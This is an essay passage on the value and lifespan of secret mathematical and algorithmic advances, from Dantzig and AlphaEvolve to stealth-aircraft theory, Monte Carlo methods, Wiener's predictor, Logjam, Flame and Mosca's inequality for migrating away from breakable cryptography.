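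George Dantzig was mathematical adviser to the US Air Force's comptroller, and colleagues had challenged him to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. Planners had no way to state a goal and search for the best way to reach it, so they followed rules of thumb set by their superiors. Dantzig had stated the general problem by July 1947 and had devised the simplex method for solving it by the end of that summer, according to INFORMS (2005), the professional society for operations research.

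George Dantzig's favourite illustration of the simplex method was assigning 70 people to 70 jobs. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to do it, too many for any computer to compare. The simplex method found the best assignment in about a second on a 1970s mainframe. Few algorithms have sped up the solution of so many kinds of problem by so much.

The Air Force had linear programming to itself only briefly. Dantzig described the problem to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in June 1947, before he had a method for solving it, and to John von Neumann that October. In 1949 economists, mathematicians and Air Force staff discussed it at a conference in Chicago, and commercial applications began in 1951. Albers (1986) reports that oil and chemical companies came to use linear programming widely to cut costs, and that the steel industry used it to evaluate ores and choose products.

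The Air Force didn't try to keep the method secret, so the case is weak evidence of how long it could have done so. It does show that a powerful method can fall far short of its holder's needs. The original task was to plan a whole sequence of deployments over time, and Dantzig still considered that problem unsolved in 1981. When he first presented linear programming to a large audience, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world isn't linear. Von Neumann replied that people should use the method only where its axioms fit. The Soviet Union had the idea eight years before the Americans but didn't use it, and so gained almost nothing.

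### What AI systems have found

AI systems now look for better algorithms directly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting points for more changes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works even when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows with larger matrices, because they can be repeatedly divided into 4 × 4 grids of blocks. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided six times, and multiplying them this way takes about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

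The new method lowers the exponent in the running time from about 2.807 to 2.792 but needs more additions. By June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) had removed the need for complex numbers. Judging by leading terms alone, an early version of that algorithm would need less arithmetic than Strassen's only for matrices with more than 10¹⁷ rows. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the extra work, which lowered that threshold to about 4,500 rows when both algorithms first convert the matrices to a more convenient form. These figures count arithmetic and ignore the conversion, so they don't guarantee a faster program.

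AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for multiplying matrices in 38 of 54 sizes and beat it in 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) also used it to lower the best proven limit on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Even if the constants were equal, this would save only about 0.2 per cent of the work for matrices with a million rows.

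Google's savings in its own operations are small percentages of very large totals. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had kept this rule to itself and used it for over a year before announcing AlphaEvolve.

Results from 2026 are more varied. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 per cent over a heavily optimised plan, and that the software company Schrödinger ran its models of molecular forces about four times faster. On a problem in running power grids, a neural network found workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent.

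The largest gains are for quantum computers that nobody has built yet. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that write quantum programs and prove in Lean that the programs are correct and how many resources they need to run. The agents improved quantum arithmetic by a factor of 290 and simulations relevant to fusion by a factor of 11, but parallel search by a factor of at most 1.4. A few weeks earlier, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) had reported smaller circuits for seven tasks and a new design for an eighth, modular inversion. Shor's attack on elliptic curves uses modular inversion to add points, so a better circuit for it brings that attack slightly closer.

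### Faster SAT solvers

AI has also been used to improve SAT solvers, and the results give reason for caution about claims of a universal solver. Ordinary SAT solvers already handle many practical formulas with millions of variables, because formulas from real problems tend to be much easier than the worst case. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes an AI system that started from five 2024 solvers and produced programs that outperformed the winners of the 2025 SAT Competition.

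Green and colleagues sorted formulas into 189 families by origin and had an AI agent write a specialized solver for each. On average, each solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to write. The new solvers were about five times faster on average than the best of four competition winners, including the time to check their answers. Without checking, they were more than a thousand times better on 32 families.

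The huge gains came from recognising which problem a formula encoded. One family of formulas encodes placing rooks on a chessboard, and its solver shows that the rules require more rooks than the rows can hold, without searching through arrangements. That solver works only on that family, and most of the others also stop without an answer when given a formula from a different family. Green and colleagues found that the agents had recombined known methods rather than inventing new ones. A solver that combined over a hundred of these specialised solvers won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, though another program won overall.

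### Faster training of AI

A holder could also use an algorithmic gain to build better AI, which might then find further gains. Google has already completed this cycle once. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The multiplication became 23 per cent faster, and total training time fell by 1 per cent.

Those two figures imply that the step took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would have saved about 5 per cent. If each new model could find another 1 per cent saving, training would take 70 rounds to become twice as fast. A rival could keep up by buying about 1 per cent more chips each round.

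Larger gains are harder for rivals to match. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which is worth as much as doubling its chips. No published result comes near a thousandfold gain in training efficiency, but if a holder achieved one, no rival could buy enough chips to compensate, and the holder could use the time saved to look for the next improvement.

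A mathematics-only AI could contribute to this loop most easily through exact improvements, such as multiplying the same matrices in fewer steps. The holder would have to train models to find out whether a new training method produces better ones.

### Percentages or orders of magnitude

Most of this evidence suggests that gains from better algorithms are gradual and spread quickly. Widely used methods have mostly improved by percentages or single-digit multiples. Outsiders extended the 48-multiplication result within weeks, and two groups improved quantum circuits within weeks of each other. The tools are also on sale. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) reports speedups of 2 to 20 times from one programmer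 working with AI agents.

Published results are a biased sample, however, because anyone with a much larger gain would have a reason not to publish it. In linear programming, a general method improved by many orders of magnitude in a single summer, but hardly anyone had worked on the problem before. Dantzig mentions a 1936 thesis that could list only 42 earlier papers on systems of linear inequalities. SAT solving, by contrast, has had sixty years of attention. The AI results fit the same pattern, with a factor of 290 in the young field of quantum programming and fractions of a per cent in matrix multiplication. A large secret gain is therefore more likely in a neglected problem than in a famous one, though a neglected problem can still matter to many fields.

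The value of a faster solver depends on how quickly solving time grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a holder's solver became a million times faster. If solving time doubles with each extra switch, the holder can handle only 20 more switches, and a 128-bit key remains out of reach. If solving time grows with the cube of the problem's size, the holder can handle problems a hundred times larger. A millionfold speedup would therefore transform large planning and engineering calculations without breaking AES. To reach Algorithmica, the holder would need a method whose solving time grows more slowly with problem size.

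The value of a better solver also depends on how useful an approximate answer is. If a haulier's routes are already within 5 per cent of the shortest possible, even a perfect solver can't shorten them by more than 5 per cent. A schedule that breaks one rule in a hundred may still be usable after a few manual changes. But a solution that satisfies 99 per cent of the rules describing a cipher usually gives the wrong key, and a proof with one false step is invalid. A perfect solver would therefore add least in logistics, where existing methods already capture most of the value, and most in codebreaking and proof.

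## How mathematics has helped weapons design

Mathematics is less directly useful in weapons design than in codebreaking. Designers can use it to avoid some experiments or find where a design falls short, but people still have to build, test and deliver the weapon. The mathematics is now public in four cases from the twentieth century, so its contribution can be separated from everything else the weapon needed.

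### Stealth aircraft and the theory of edges

A radar set sends out radio waves and picks up their echo from a metal object. Predicting that echo exactly requires solving the equations of electromagnetism for the object's shape. By the 1950s physicists had done this for only a few simple shapes, such as a sphere or an infinitely long cylinder, and even those solutions were of little practical use when the waves were much shorter than the object.

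Engineers relied on an approximation called physical optics. It treats each point on the side facing the radar as part of an endless flat sheet and assumes no electric current flows on the far side. This ignores the edges, where the real current is different.

In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev corrected physical optics by adding an extra current, concentrated near the edges of a body, to the current that physical optics already covers. Close to an edge, a large body looks much like an endless wedge, a case physicists could already solve, so he used the wedge to work out what each edge adds to the echo. L. A. Vaynshteyn's foreword notes that the extra current is sometimes the main source of the echo. The chapters deal with strips, discs, cylinders and cones, not aircraft.

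A Soviet publisher sold the book openly. The US Air Force translated it in 1971 and approved the translation for unlimited public release. A few years later Denys Overholser, an engineer at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's unit for advanced projects, came across the translation. According to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser*, he realised that a computer could predict an aircraft's radar reflection before anyone built it. His program, ECHO 1, shaped the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works at the time, called Ufimtsev's work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology".

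Lockheed Martin's account is a tribute to its own engineer, and stealth had other origins besides the theory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* reports that Lockheed had already cut the radar reflection of its A-12 and SR-71 spy planes a hundredfold, long before Overholser read the translation. CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, which draws on a history by Peter Westwick, traces stealth to several lines of research, including radar-absorbing materials, which the United States and other countries had studied since the Second World War. The Air Force also had a pressing reason to pay for the work, because Soviet-made air defences had destroyed many American-made aircraft over Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab–Israeli War.

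Lockheed then had to make an aircraft fly even though engineers had shaped it to evade radar rather than to fly well. The first of two demonstrators flew in December 1977, and both eventually crashed. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, twenty-one years after the book was published. As with linear programming, the Soviet Union had the mathematics first, but the United States made more use of it.

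### Monte Carlo and shock waves

In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness. He wondered what the chances were of winning Canfield, a 52-card game, as he recalled in a passage reprinted in *A bit of history*. Calculating the answer from the rules is very hard, but anyone can estimate it by playing a hundred games and counting the wins.

If 30 games out of 100 are won, the true rate is probably within about 5 percentage points of 30 per cent. With 10,000 games, the margin falls to about half a point. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many games. This rule holds however complicated the game is, whereas checking every case quickly becomes impossible. Twelve variables, each tried at ten values, give a trillion cases.

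Ulam worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the spring of 1946 he attended a review there of calculations done on ENIAC, the first electronic computer. Metropolis (1987), in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, recounts that Ulam knew mathematicians had given up on statistical sampling because the arithmetic was tedious, and saw that ENIAC made it practical. Ulam took the idea to John von Neumann, who in March 1947 sent the laboratory a plan for applying it to neutrons in fissile material. Eckhardt (1987) calls this plan the first formulation of a Monte Carlo computation for an electronic computer. The program follows one neutron at a time and draws a random number to determine the outcome of each chance event. After enough neutrons the results stabilize, as the win rate in solitaire does over many games.

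Enrico Fermi had used the Monte Carlo method in Rome in the early 1930s, before there were electronic computers. He worked on a small adding machine when he couldn't sleep, and the accuracy of his "guesses" astonished his colleagues, but he never published the method. ENIAC made it practical for large problems, though the method still depended on measurements. The rules of solitaire determine all the odds in the game, but only experiments can establish how likely a neutron is to do one thing or another when it meets a nucleus.

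The early calculations also left a lot out. The first nine Monte Carlo problems on ENIAC ignored the motion of the material and the effects of radiation. The calculations that Ulam heard about in 1946 used a simplified model of a hydrogen bomb, and Metropolis remembers "guarded optimism" that such a weapon was feasible. That optimism was partly due to the model's omissions. By 1950, Ulam and others had shown with more careful calculations that the design then under study would not work.

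Weapons scientists also had to calculate shock waves. A shock is a jump in pressure far thinner than the gap between the grid points in a computer simulation, so a straightforward calculation goes wrong there. Von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer addressed this with artificial viscosity, a fictitious friction that spreads the jump over several points and leaves the flow on either side nearly right. Two of their colleagues tested it on ENIAC. Von Neumann and Richtmyer published the method in 1950, and astrophysicists now use it to study exploding stars.

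The Monte Carlo method became public even sooner. The Rand Corporation and two government bodies held a symposium on it in Los Angeles by mid-1949, just over two years after von Neumann's letter.

### Wald's cheaper tests

During the war, the United States restricted some mathematics that was not about weapons themselves, such as Abraham Wald's sequential analysis, a method for deciding when to stop testing something.

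Comparing two kinds of ammunition could take thousands of rounds. An officer told W. Allen Wallis, who directed a group of statisticians at Columbia University, that an experienced observer could often see the answer after a few hundred. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account of what followed. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman thought there might be a mathematical rule for stopping early, but doubted they could work it out quickly, so they took the problem to Wald. He expected nothing to come of it, but two days later he phoned to say that such tests existed, that they were more powerful than the usual ones, and that he knew how to construct them.

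Suppose 90 per cent of the shells in a good batch work, but only 70 per cent in a bad one. The tester starts with a score of 1. Each shell that works multiplies the score by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, because a success is that many times as likely if the batch is good. Each dud multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, or one third. The tester accepts the batch if the score reaches 19 and rejects it if the score falls to 1/19, which limits the chance of either mistake to about 5 per cent. The tester can reject a batch after as few as three shells, if all are duds, or accept it after twelve, if all work. By Wald's approximate formula, the test takes an average of 23 shells for a good batch and 17 for a bad one. A test that fixes the number of shells in advance needs about 40 to be as reliable.

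Halving the number of shots saves ammunition and brings a decision sooner. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which organised much of America's wartime science, therefore decided "to keep the results out of the reach of the enemy" for a time. Wald (1945) gives this explanation in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, as quoted in *A Review of Sequential Analysis* by Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020). Wald's paper appeared in an ordinary statistics journal in June 1945, about two years after the discovery and before the war with Japan had ended.

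Wald's rule made test firings more informative but did not improve the shells themselves, so it was useful only to someone who already had guns, a range and a factory. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, thousands of wartime production facilities used the method. An organisation also has to be willing to stop testing early. Wojton and colleagues, writing for an institute that advises the Pentagon, found that Pentagon testers still underuse sequential methods, partly because their plans fix the number of trials long beforehand. Medical researchers use such methods often.

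### Wiener's predictor and his refusal

An anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim where the bomber would be. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, began working on this problem in 1940. His method measures how strongly a plane's movements at one moment relate to its movements a few seconds later. It then uses those measurements and the plane's recent positions to calculate the forecast with the smallest average squared error.

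Wiener judged predictors by their average squared error because he could minimise it, although gunners care about hits. Suppose a shell has to burst within 50 yards of the plane. A predictor that is always 60 yards out never scores a hit, and its average squared error is 3,600. One that is 10 yards out nine times in ten and 300 yards out the tenth time hits 90 per cent of the time, but its average squared error is 9,090, so it ranks below the predictor that never hits. Wiener admitted in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) that his definition had "serious faults" of this kind, but he knew no way to handle the real problem directly.

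Wiener tried the method on a recorded flight from an army range. It used 10 seconds of past positions to predict 20 seconds ahead, and did not do substantially better than existing practice. The historian Peter Galison explains in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) that Wiener never got his predictor to work more than a couple of seconds ahead. The mathematics was correct, and no other formula that adds up weighted past positions could achieve a smaller average squared error from the same statistics. But the aircraft's recent positions did not contain enough information about what the pilot would do next.

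Wiener's report stayed confidential until 1960. Secrecy could not have kept the theory from the Soviet Union, because Andrei Kolmogorov had published much of it before Wiener started. According to Wiener's *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, Kolmogorov had mainly worked out how small the error could be, while Wiener wanted a way to achieve it with a working device. The theory also shows how to separate a signal from noise, which made it valuable to engineers who did not work on anti-aircraft weapons.

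After the war an engineer, from Boeing according to Triclot, asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper to help with guided missiles. Wiener refused and published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act", and he promised not to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". His position was nearly the opposite of Hardy's clear conscience seven years earlier.

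The refusal had little practical effect. Wiener acknowledged that the paper belonged to the government and that the engineer could get it from there, so his protest was "pro forma". In 1950 he publicly described prediction theory and named aircraft prediction as his original motive.

### What simulation can replace

Simulation lets a state replace some weapons experiments with computation when a treaty forbids testing, a test would reveal the programme, or each test would use up scarce material. A computer model combines equations for how matter moves and reacts with measured properties of the materials to calculate what would happen. Designers can reject bad ideas before building anything and save experiments for questions they can't answer by computation. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on supercomputers, inspections and smaller experiments to judge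 whether its ageing weapons still work.

With a faster algorithm, these calculations can take less computing time or include more detail, though the gain in detail can be small. Many simulations divide space into small cells and advance in short time steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so the work grows by a factor of 16. An algorithm a thousand times faster would therefore allow cells only about 5.6 times narrower. A fourfold speedup, like the one the company Schrödinger obtained from AlphaEvolve for molecular forces, would allow cells about 30 per cent narrower. Monte Carlo methods benefit more, because a thousandfold speedup reduces their random error by a factor of about 32.

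Neither gain helps if the measurements are wrong. Someone who simulates a million games of solitaire with a card missing from the deck will get a precise but wrong estimate of the odds of winning with a full deck. Theory can be poor at predicting how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, so a designer without measurements has to guess. A mathematics-only AI can calculate the consequences of each guess but can't tell which one is right.

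Engineers distinguish between verification, which means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which means checking whether those equations describe the real object. Formal proof can help a great deal with verification. Validation requires someone to compare the program's predictions with an experiment, preferably one the programmers did not use to adjust the program. France carried out six nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to collect data for the simulations that would replace testing, and then stopped. India said it carried out its 1998 tests partly to collect data for computer simulation.

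A better simulation algorithm is probably most useful to states that have already done many nuclear tests, because they can check its output against the results. They keep those results and their simulation programs secret by law. A newcomer could run the same algorithm but would have much less idea when to trust its output. If so, a breakthrough in simulation would tend to widen the lead of established nuclear powers more than it would help new ones emerge.

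Calculation may not be what holds back a state seeking its first nuclear weapon. Metropolis recalls that punched-card machines handled the "relatively simple calculations that led to Hiroshima". The wartime bomb project spent most of its money on plants to produce fissile material, which no theorem could have replaced. A state that has the material must still manufacture a reliable weapon and get it past the other side's defences.

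### The Navier–Stokes proofs

Weapons designers cannot use the most famous recent theorems about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the speed and pressure of a fluid change over time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions of these equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speed, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (Live Science, September 2026). On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, which Terence Tao described in a post that month.

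A much simpler equation behaves similarly. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its square and starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − *t*) after *t* seconds. It reaches 2 after half a second and 10 after nine tenths of a second, and becomes infinite at one second.

Knowing that blow-up is possible does not make a simulation faster. An engineer wants approximate speeds in a particular flow, and computing them takes as much arithmetic as it did before the proofs. Real fluids also don't reach infinite speed, because they are made of molecules and the equations stop describing them accurately long before that point.

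The equations in these proofs also describe fluids that cannot be compressed, whereas an explosion compresses the material around it. For compressible gases, mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that a smooth flow can turn into a shock. Researchers could still simulate explosions, because artificial viscosity lets the calculation continue through the shock. The new proofs might eventually suggest better numerical methods, for example by showing where a simulation needs smaller cells. Someone would still have to develop such a method and show that it was faster on relevant flows.

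### The difference from codebreaking

In cryptanalysis, a mathematical result can be nearly a complete weapon. Once Castryck and Decru had written their attack on SIKE, they had nothing left to build. Ufimtsev's theory, by contrast, was used against an enemy only after Lockheed had combined it with computers, materials, flight controls and years of testing. Someone with a secret improvement to the theory could have predicted radar echoes more accurately, but would still have needed an aircraft.

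The closest parallel to codebreaking is a better algorithm for existing weapons. Wiener's predictor required new apparatus, but many modern weapons run on software, so an update could give thousands of them a better way to track targets or remove noise from signals. Whoever has the algorithm must still own the weapons and have sensors good enough to benefit from it, while a codebreaker needs neither the weapons nor the sensors.

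## What a secret result is worth and how long it lasts

A codebreaker can use a new algorithm as soon as it works, but the advantage is temporary. The window of advantage runs from the holder's first use of a secret result until others find it or replace what it attacks. Even a short window can be very valuable, because some breaks also expose messages sent years earlier.

### Reading and forging

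A holder who could quickly recover private keys for RSA and elliptic-curve schemes could decrypt any traffic they intercepted. They could also forge signatures to pose as a bank's website, send out malicious software as an official update, or steal cryptocurrency. A Bitcoin payment is a message that the owner signs with a private key, and no bank can reverse a forged one. Many of these systems rely on the same few algorithms. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several methods that it doesn't approve. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that some of these are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies.

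A new method for breaking encryption can also expose old messages. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic for years and decrypt it once a method is found, provided the recording includes the exchange that set up the key. Changing keys later doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a 2026 White House executive order, warns that adversaries may be collecting American data now to decrypt once they have large quantum computers. The NSA says they are already collecting it. A mathematical method that ran on ordinary computers would let them decrypt that data sooner.

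Breaking a signature scheme mostly affects what happens after the break. Someone who learns to forge software updates in 2030 can't use them to attack a phone in 2020. Once phones and browsers stop accepting the broken scheme, forged updates and fake websites that rely on it stop working. The forger might still backdate a contract, unless someone kept a reliable record of when the parties signed it.

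### One calculation for many targets

The best public estimate of what a secret break could expose dates from 2015. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found that attackers on Diffie–Hellman key exchange could reuse one huge calculation against millions of targets.

The small exchange described earlier shows how. Both parties used powers of 3 and remainders after division by 17. Before listening to anyone, an attacker can work out which powers of 3 give the small primes:

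| Remainder | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

When one party publishes 15, the attacker splits it into 3 × 5 and adds the exponents for 3 and 5, which are 1 and 5, to get the secret exponent, 6. The other party publishes 13, which isn't in the table, so the attacker multiplies it by 3 to get 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the prime. The exponent for 5 is 5, and multiplying by 3 added 1 to the exponent, so the secret exponent is 4. The table doesn't depend on either party's secret, so it works against everyone who uses the same prime.

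Adrian and colleagues did this in practice with 512-bit primes, which many servers still accepted because of American export rules from the 1990s. Preparing the table for one prime took a week on a few thousand processor cores. After that, finding each secret took about 70 seconds. They also discovered a flaw, Logjam, that let an attacker sitting between a browser and a server make them use a prime this short.

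The table for a 1,024-bit prime would take an estimated 45 million core-years to compute, and each secret would then take about 30 core-days. The table therefore takes as much computing as finding about 550 million secrets, and would hardly be worth computing if everyone had a different prime. But software makers had built the same few primes into their products. A table for one 1,024-bit prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular websites that use encryption. A table for a second prime would have let them read connections to 26 per cent of the servers that administrators control remotely through the SSH system, and 66 per cent of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that use the IPsec standard. Organisations use VPNs to link their offices privately over the public internet.

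Completing the second, harder half of the calculation within a year might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, using special chips. The American government's codebreaking and signals programme had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describe a system that decrypted VPN traffic just by listening. It needed both sides of the key exchange, as this attack would, and aimed to recover 100,000 keys an hour.

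Adrian and colleagues concluded that the documents fit such a break but don't prove it. The hourly target is a problem for their explanation because, at 30 core-days per key, meeting it would require 72 million ordinary cores. The agency would have needed special hardware for this step too, or a way to get many keys from each exchange.

None of this required a secret theorem. Mathematicians knew that one table would work against many targets, but most of the people choosing the primes apparently didn't. The defence, using larger primes, was also public. NIST had recommended moving away from 1,024-bit primes since 2010, and preparing a table for a 2,048-bit prime takes about a billion times as much work.

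### Ultra and the need to hide it

Anyone who acts on decrypted messages risks revealing that they can read them. Britain faced this problem throughout the Second World War with Ultra, its name for intelligence from the enemy's more important ciphers, including those Germany produced with its Enigma machines. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park, where the British broke these ciphers, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

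At some stages of the war, the Allies sank 40 to 60 per cent of the ships leaving southern Europe for North Africa, and they often knew the ships' movements from decrypts. Hinsley (1993) explains in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that commanders could not attack a ship until an aircraft or submarine had sighted it and sent a signal that the enemy would intercept. The crew didn't know why they had been sent there. Germany and Italy concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25.

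Protecting the secret was harder in the Atlantic, because the British used Ultra to steer convoys away from U-boats and couldn't stage a sighting to explain why a convoy wasn't there. The Germans could see that they had more U-boats at sea but were finding fewer convoys. So the British spread a story about miraculous radar, partly through letters home from captured U-boat crews. A German inquiry considered whether Enigma was unsafe but blamed the radar instead.

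Secrecy also limited how much Britain could tell its allies. Britain sent Moscow summaries of German plans but attributed them to senior German officers passing information through Switzerland. It hid the real source because the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers and might have discovered it there. Meanwhile, a Soviet agent inside Bletchley Park was passing actual decrypts to Moscow.

A defender can end an attacker's access by upgrading a cipher, without knowing that the attacker had broken it. In February 1942 the U-boats began using a version of Enigma with four wheels instead of three, and Bletchley Park couldn't read messages sent with it until December, though the Germans never established that the British were reading Enigma.

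Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, an earlier lecture (Hinsley, 1992), argues that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942 and the Allies would have needed at least another year to conquer North Africa. U-boats would also have sunk far more shipping. The tonnage they sank fell from 282,000 a month in early 1941 to 120,000 in the second half of the year, largely because of the decrypts, which saved about 350 ships. The Allies could not then have landed in Normandy in 1944 and might have had to wait until 1946.

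The early steps of this argument are much firmer than its conclusion. Historians can compare the decrypts with the orders that followed, but an invasion in 1946 is hypothetical. In 1993 an audience member pointed out that the atom bomb might have ended the war sooner, and Hinsley agreed that the Allies might well have dropped it on Germany. The Allies might also have moved forces from the Pacific, a possibility Hinsley had considered the year before. He called such reasoning "a difficult exercise, not to say a dubious one". The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records his lower estimate of between one and two years.

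Even the lower estimate is remarkable for codebreaking. But Hinsley firmly denied that Ultra won the war, since Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it. Knowing the enemy's plans also didn't always prevent defeat. The British read full details of the German attack on Crete in good time and still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses on the Germans.

The value of a decrypt also depended on how quickly it arrived. Enigma carried orders for that day or the next, so a message was useless after a week. Another German system, which the British called Fish, carried longer-term plans between the highest headquarters, and these stayed useful for about a month. Most of what armies transmit soon becomes worthless, but an old archive can still identify agents or describe a weapon still in service.

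### A forgery leaves evidence

An attacker can read messages in private without leaving a trace on the victim's computers, but one who uses a forged signature gives the victim a sample of the attack, as the makers of Flame did.

Flame was spying software that investigators discovered in May 2012, mainly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Experts believed that one or more governments had made it. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. Its makers got the signature by exploiting a weakness in MD5, a hash function, and not by stealing or calculating Microsoft's private key.

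A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, 128 bits long in the case of MD5. Signing a long file directly would be slow, so people sign its fingerprint. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2⁶⁵ MD5 operations, but in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a much faster way. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two others showed how an attacker can choose a different beginning for each file, then add calculated blocks that make the fingerprints match.

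Flame's makers prepared two certificates this way, one harmless and one that allowed its owner to sign software. A Microsoft licensing service signed the harmless one, and Flame's makers copied the signature onto the other. CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, dates the forgery to February 2010, so it went unnoticed for more than two years.

Microsoft had told outside certificate issuers to stop signing with MD5 by January 2009, after Stevens and colleagues demonstrated a similar forgery, but it overlooked its own licensing service. From June 2009 anyone could download working code for such an attack. Flame's makers still used an unpublished method. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimate that it took about 40,000 core-hours per attempt, around 27 times as much computation as the published method,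 and found no sign of superior technique. Flame's makers may have developed their attack before the code came out, but by the time they used it, the attack still worked more because of Microsoft's oversight than because of secret mathematics.

Only one of the two certificates was ever found. Stevens had written a program that could recognise one member of a colliding pair and reconstruct the colliding part of the other, and this revealed that the attack was new. Microsoft issued an advisory within a week of Flame's discovery being announced and invalidated the affected part of its certificate system. Anyone who wants to keep a signature break secret therefore has to use it rarely and against carefully chosen targets, as Flame's makers seem to have done.

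### Mosca's inequality

Microsoft could shut down one service quickly. Replacing an algorithm everywhere takes years, and the cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when to start. It uses three lengths of time:

- *x* is how long the data must stay secret;
- *y* is how long it will take to move to new cryptography;
- *z* is how long it will be before someone can break the old cryptography.

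In *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, Mosca (2017) advises people to worry if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how many years a message must stay secret, *y* is how many years the old system will stay in use, and *z* is how many years remain until it is broken. If the inequality holds, someone who recorded the last message sent under the old system can read it while it still needs to be secret.

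Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years and changing its systems will take four years. The table compares a public forecast that the ministry's encryption will be broken in twelve years with a break that a rival already has.

| | Public forecast | Break already held in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy needed, *x* | 10 years | 10 years |
| Migration time, *y* | 4 years | 4 years |
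| Time to a break, *z* | 12 years | 0 |
| *x* + *y* − *z* | 2 years | 14 years |
| Messages at risk | Those sent in the last two years before the switch | Those sent in the past ten years and the next four |

In the first case, the ministry can avoid the whole loss by finishing the switch in two years instead of four. In the second, even an instant switch would leave ten years of recorded messages at risk, and each year of delay adds another year of messages. The ministry doesn't know which case applies. If it relies on the public forecast while a rival has the break, it will think only two years of messages are at risk, when the true figure is fourteen.

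In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that systems meant to keep long-term secrets should be the first to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption. Builders of quantum computers usually announce their progress, but a mathematical discovery can give much less warning. An encryption method forecast to last twelve more years could become breakable overnight, and only the discoverer would know.

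For signatures, *x* is usually close to zero, so the test is whether *y* > *z*. Mosca warns that if it is, systems will fail with no quick fix. Rushing isn't safe either, because hurried programmers write vulnerable software.

### How far the replacement has got

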